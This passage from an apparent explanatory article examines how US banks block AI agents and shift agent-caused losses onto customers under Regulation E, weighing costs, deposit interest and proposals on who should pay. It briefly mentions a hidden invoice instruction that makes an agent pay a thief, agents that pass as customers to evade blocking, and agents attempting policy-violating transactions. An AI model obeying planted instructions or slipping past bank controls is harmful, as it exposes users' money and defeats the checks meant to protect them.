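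The question between users and banks, which Mondaq calls largely settled, is settled only for people. Colliander notes that no regulator or court has decided whether an AI agent counts as an authorised intermediary under this exception. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A court could treat the agent as the customer's tool, so that the customer made the payment, or treat the agent's provider as the person to whom the customer gave access. The customer would probably lose either way if the agent had simply made a mistake.

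An attack is harder to classify. If a hidden instruction in an invoice makes the agent pay a thief, the customer can argue that the transfer was unauthorised, since they never gave the thief authority or a password. The bank can answer that the payment instruction came from an agent the customer had given access to the account.

| What happens | Likely result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen bank card | Unauthorised, so the limits apply |
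| The user gives the agent a password, and it overpays a bill | Probably authorised, so the user bears the loss |
| The user turns the agent off in its settings but does not tell the bank, and it pays again | Probably still authorised |
| The user tells the bank that the agent has lost its permission, and it pays again | Probably unauthorised |
| A hidden instruction makes the agent pay a thief | Nobody knows yet |

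Consumers cannot waive their rights under the act by agreement with a bank or anyone else, although a bank may promise more protection than the act requires. The new terms at Wells Fargo and JPMorgan therefore apply only as far as the law allows. They mostly repeat the law on transfers that the act already treats as authorised, and they should not affect the customer's rights under the act when a transfer is unauthorised.

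Wells Fargo's proof requirement is the most vulnerable part. Under the act, the customer has to notify the bank, and can do so by telephone. If the bank refused a claim from a customer who gave proper notice but kept no proof of changing the agent's settings, it would be adding a condition that the act does not contain. The notice rule also suggests an answer to Duffus. A customer who told only the agent to stop may be liable if it continues, but one who also told the bank should have the act's protection. Customers should therefore notify the bank, keep a record of the notice, and change the password, since only the new password stops the agent.

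PYMNTS reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds to dispute an agent's purchase. Credit card law, for example, lets customers dispute a charge for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed, but Regulation E has no such rule for debit cards. Neither credit card law nor Regulation E clearly covers a purchase where the seller delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

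The act also protects only consumers, so the accounting firm whose agent misdirected $60,000 of a client's money would depend mainly on its contract with the bank and on a separate part of American commercial law. Under that law, a business generally bears the loss if the bank accepted the payment in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure the two had agreed on.

### What blocking and terms each achieved

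Blocking the agent prevents losses, while the new terms only change who bears them. Suppose 4,000 of the bill-paying agent's 10,000 users have accounts at banks that block it. Without other controls, the agent would have made 80,000 payments a month for them, 40 of them wrong, with losses of $12,000. Blocking prevents those losses, but the users then have to make the 80,000 payments by hand. At a minute each, that takes 1,333 hours, so blocking saves them $9 for each hour they spend.

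If the provider has already installed good controls, the same users would have lost only $1,680, and blocking saves them $1.26 an hour. Blocking makes most sense against badly built agents, but a ban on all outside agents also blocks the well-built ones. However, a ban removes the risk of a disaster, such as the $5 million fault, which these averages leave out. A bank that cannot reliably tell agents apart may reasonably give more weight to removing that risk than to some lost convenience.

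Blocking can fail because an agent that logs in with the customer's password can look like the customer. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks detected agents inside customers' accounts, some of them attempting transactions that violated the banks' policies. Nobody outside the banks knows how many agents they missed. Blocking may also push customers towards less visible methods, which would make it harder for the bank to apply a cap or recognise a faulty agent.

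The terms don't make agents less convenient, since customers can go on using them wherever the bank doesn't block them. The terms might prevent some losses by scaring people into withdrawing an agent's access. But few people read terms, and Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, told Wired that the banks' messages would probably not deter the keenest users. She also pointed out that consumers approve goals, not every click. Treating each of the agent's instructions as the customer's own therefore poorly reflects what the customer approved.

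| | Blocking | Terms that make the customer responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | Prevents those by agents the bank detects | Prevents few, if any |
| Cost to customers | They pay bills by hand and may earn less interest | They bear losses the bank might otherwise have refunded |
| Main weakness | Agents can pass as the customer | The act overrides the terms for unauthorised transfers |
| Benefit to the bank | Fewer disputes, and it keeps deposits | Fewer refunds |

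Besides preventing wrong payments, blocking agents would help banks keep deposits that pay customers little or no interest. The average American checking account pays 0.1 percent. According to a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm unrelated to Apollo Research, agents could move idle money into accounts that pay between 3.3 and 5 percent. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, according to the report's figures as relayed by Albu. Paying 3 percent on them would cost the banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

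For some customers, this matters more than the errors. A household with $8,000 that it does not need for bills earns $8 a year at 0.1 percent interest and $264 at 3.3 percent, a difference of about $21 a month. The bill-paying agent's mistakes cost an average user $3 a month without controls and 42 cents with them. The household could move the money without an agent, and an agent with permission to move savings could do more damage than one that pays bills. Still, a bank that blocks agents might cost this household more than it saves.

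The liability questions are real, and a bank that wanted only to keep deposits would not need to rewrite its terms, so it would be too cynical to call safety only a pretext. But the banks told regulators that agents might move idle deposits, so they were plainly worried about that too. Apollo's economist added that losing cheap deposits could affect lending and the wider financial system.

A bank could admit the agent and still prevent most of the harm by giving it a login with its own payee list and daily cap. This probably makes the bank the party that can prevent large losses at the lowest cost. But a bank whose terms put every loss on the customer saves nothing in refunds by building such a login, and one that worries about its deposits may prefer not to. Some may build one anyway to attract customers who want agents. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*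 (Beliūnas, 2026) says that some of the banks blocking agents are also helping to design an official way in for Meta's agents.

### Who should pay, according to the parties

The banks argue that the customer chose the agent and gave it access, often without telling the bank. This is fair for an agent that logs in with a password, because the bank sees only a correct login and cannot compare a payment with the user's request. It is less convincing for the banks' own agents. Colliander reports that Citi's new terms do not cover those agents, and Luca Cian, a professor at the University of Virginia, told Wired that the banks were locking out other companies' agents while building their own.

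Bill Demchak, PNC's chief executive, wants AI developers to bear losses from the accidents their systems cause. The Korea Daily quotes him comparing technology companies that handle people's money to children with a new toy. His view suits his bank, which would otherwise face some of the claims, but Calabresi's test gives it some support because the company behind an agent can test it, compare each payment with the request, and stop every copy after a fault. According to PYMNTS, a New York enforcement attorney also said at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

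Agent providers' terms place the responsibility on users, and OpenAI's terms tell users to contact their bank or payment company when something goes wrong. But Wells Fargo treats an agent's instruction as the user's own. Both companies' terms leave the user with the loss, although each company can take steps to prevent it that the user cannot. Demchak's proposal would need a new law or a contract between banks and developers, because a bank's agreement with its customer cannot oblige OpenAI or Meta to pay.

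Consumer advocates have concentrated on changing who owes what to the user. Loyal Agents proposes a duty of loyalty that would make it harder for a company to treat an agent's harmful choice as the user's problem. Earlier, the National Consumer Law Center and other groups supported a bill introduced in Congress in 2024 that would extend the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to payments that fraudsters trick people into making. Depending on its final wording, the bill would help some users if a fraudster deceived their agent, but not if the agent made an ordinary mistake.

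Albu reports that federal regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and that officials think the law may need to be clearer about how customers authorise agents and who is liable when something goes wrong. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that the federal banking agencies spent 2026 excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect litigation over how far existing consumer law reaches.

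California is examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who let AI agents into their accounts, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported in early December. A day earlier, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) had reported growing official interest in the banks' liability policies. An examination does not establish that any bank broke the law. PYMNTS's *California Moves Into Federal Consumer Protection Void Under Chopra* (2026) describes a wider state effort, which this examination fits, to fill the gap left by the federal government's retreat from consumer finance. Rohit Chopra, a former head of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, leads that effort. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act lets states protect consumers more strongly, although national banks can argue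 that federal banking law overrides some state rules.

A regulator can welcome the blocking and still object to the terms without contradiction, since only the blocking stops payments. But a rule that made banks pay for agents' mistakes could lead them to block more agents, because a bank that admits no agents has none of their mistakes to refund. Making the agent's provider pay would remove that incentive, though banks would still have a reason to block agents to protect $1.6 trillion in deposits.
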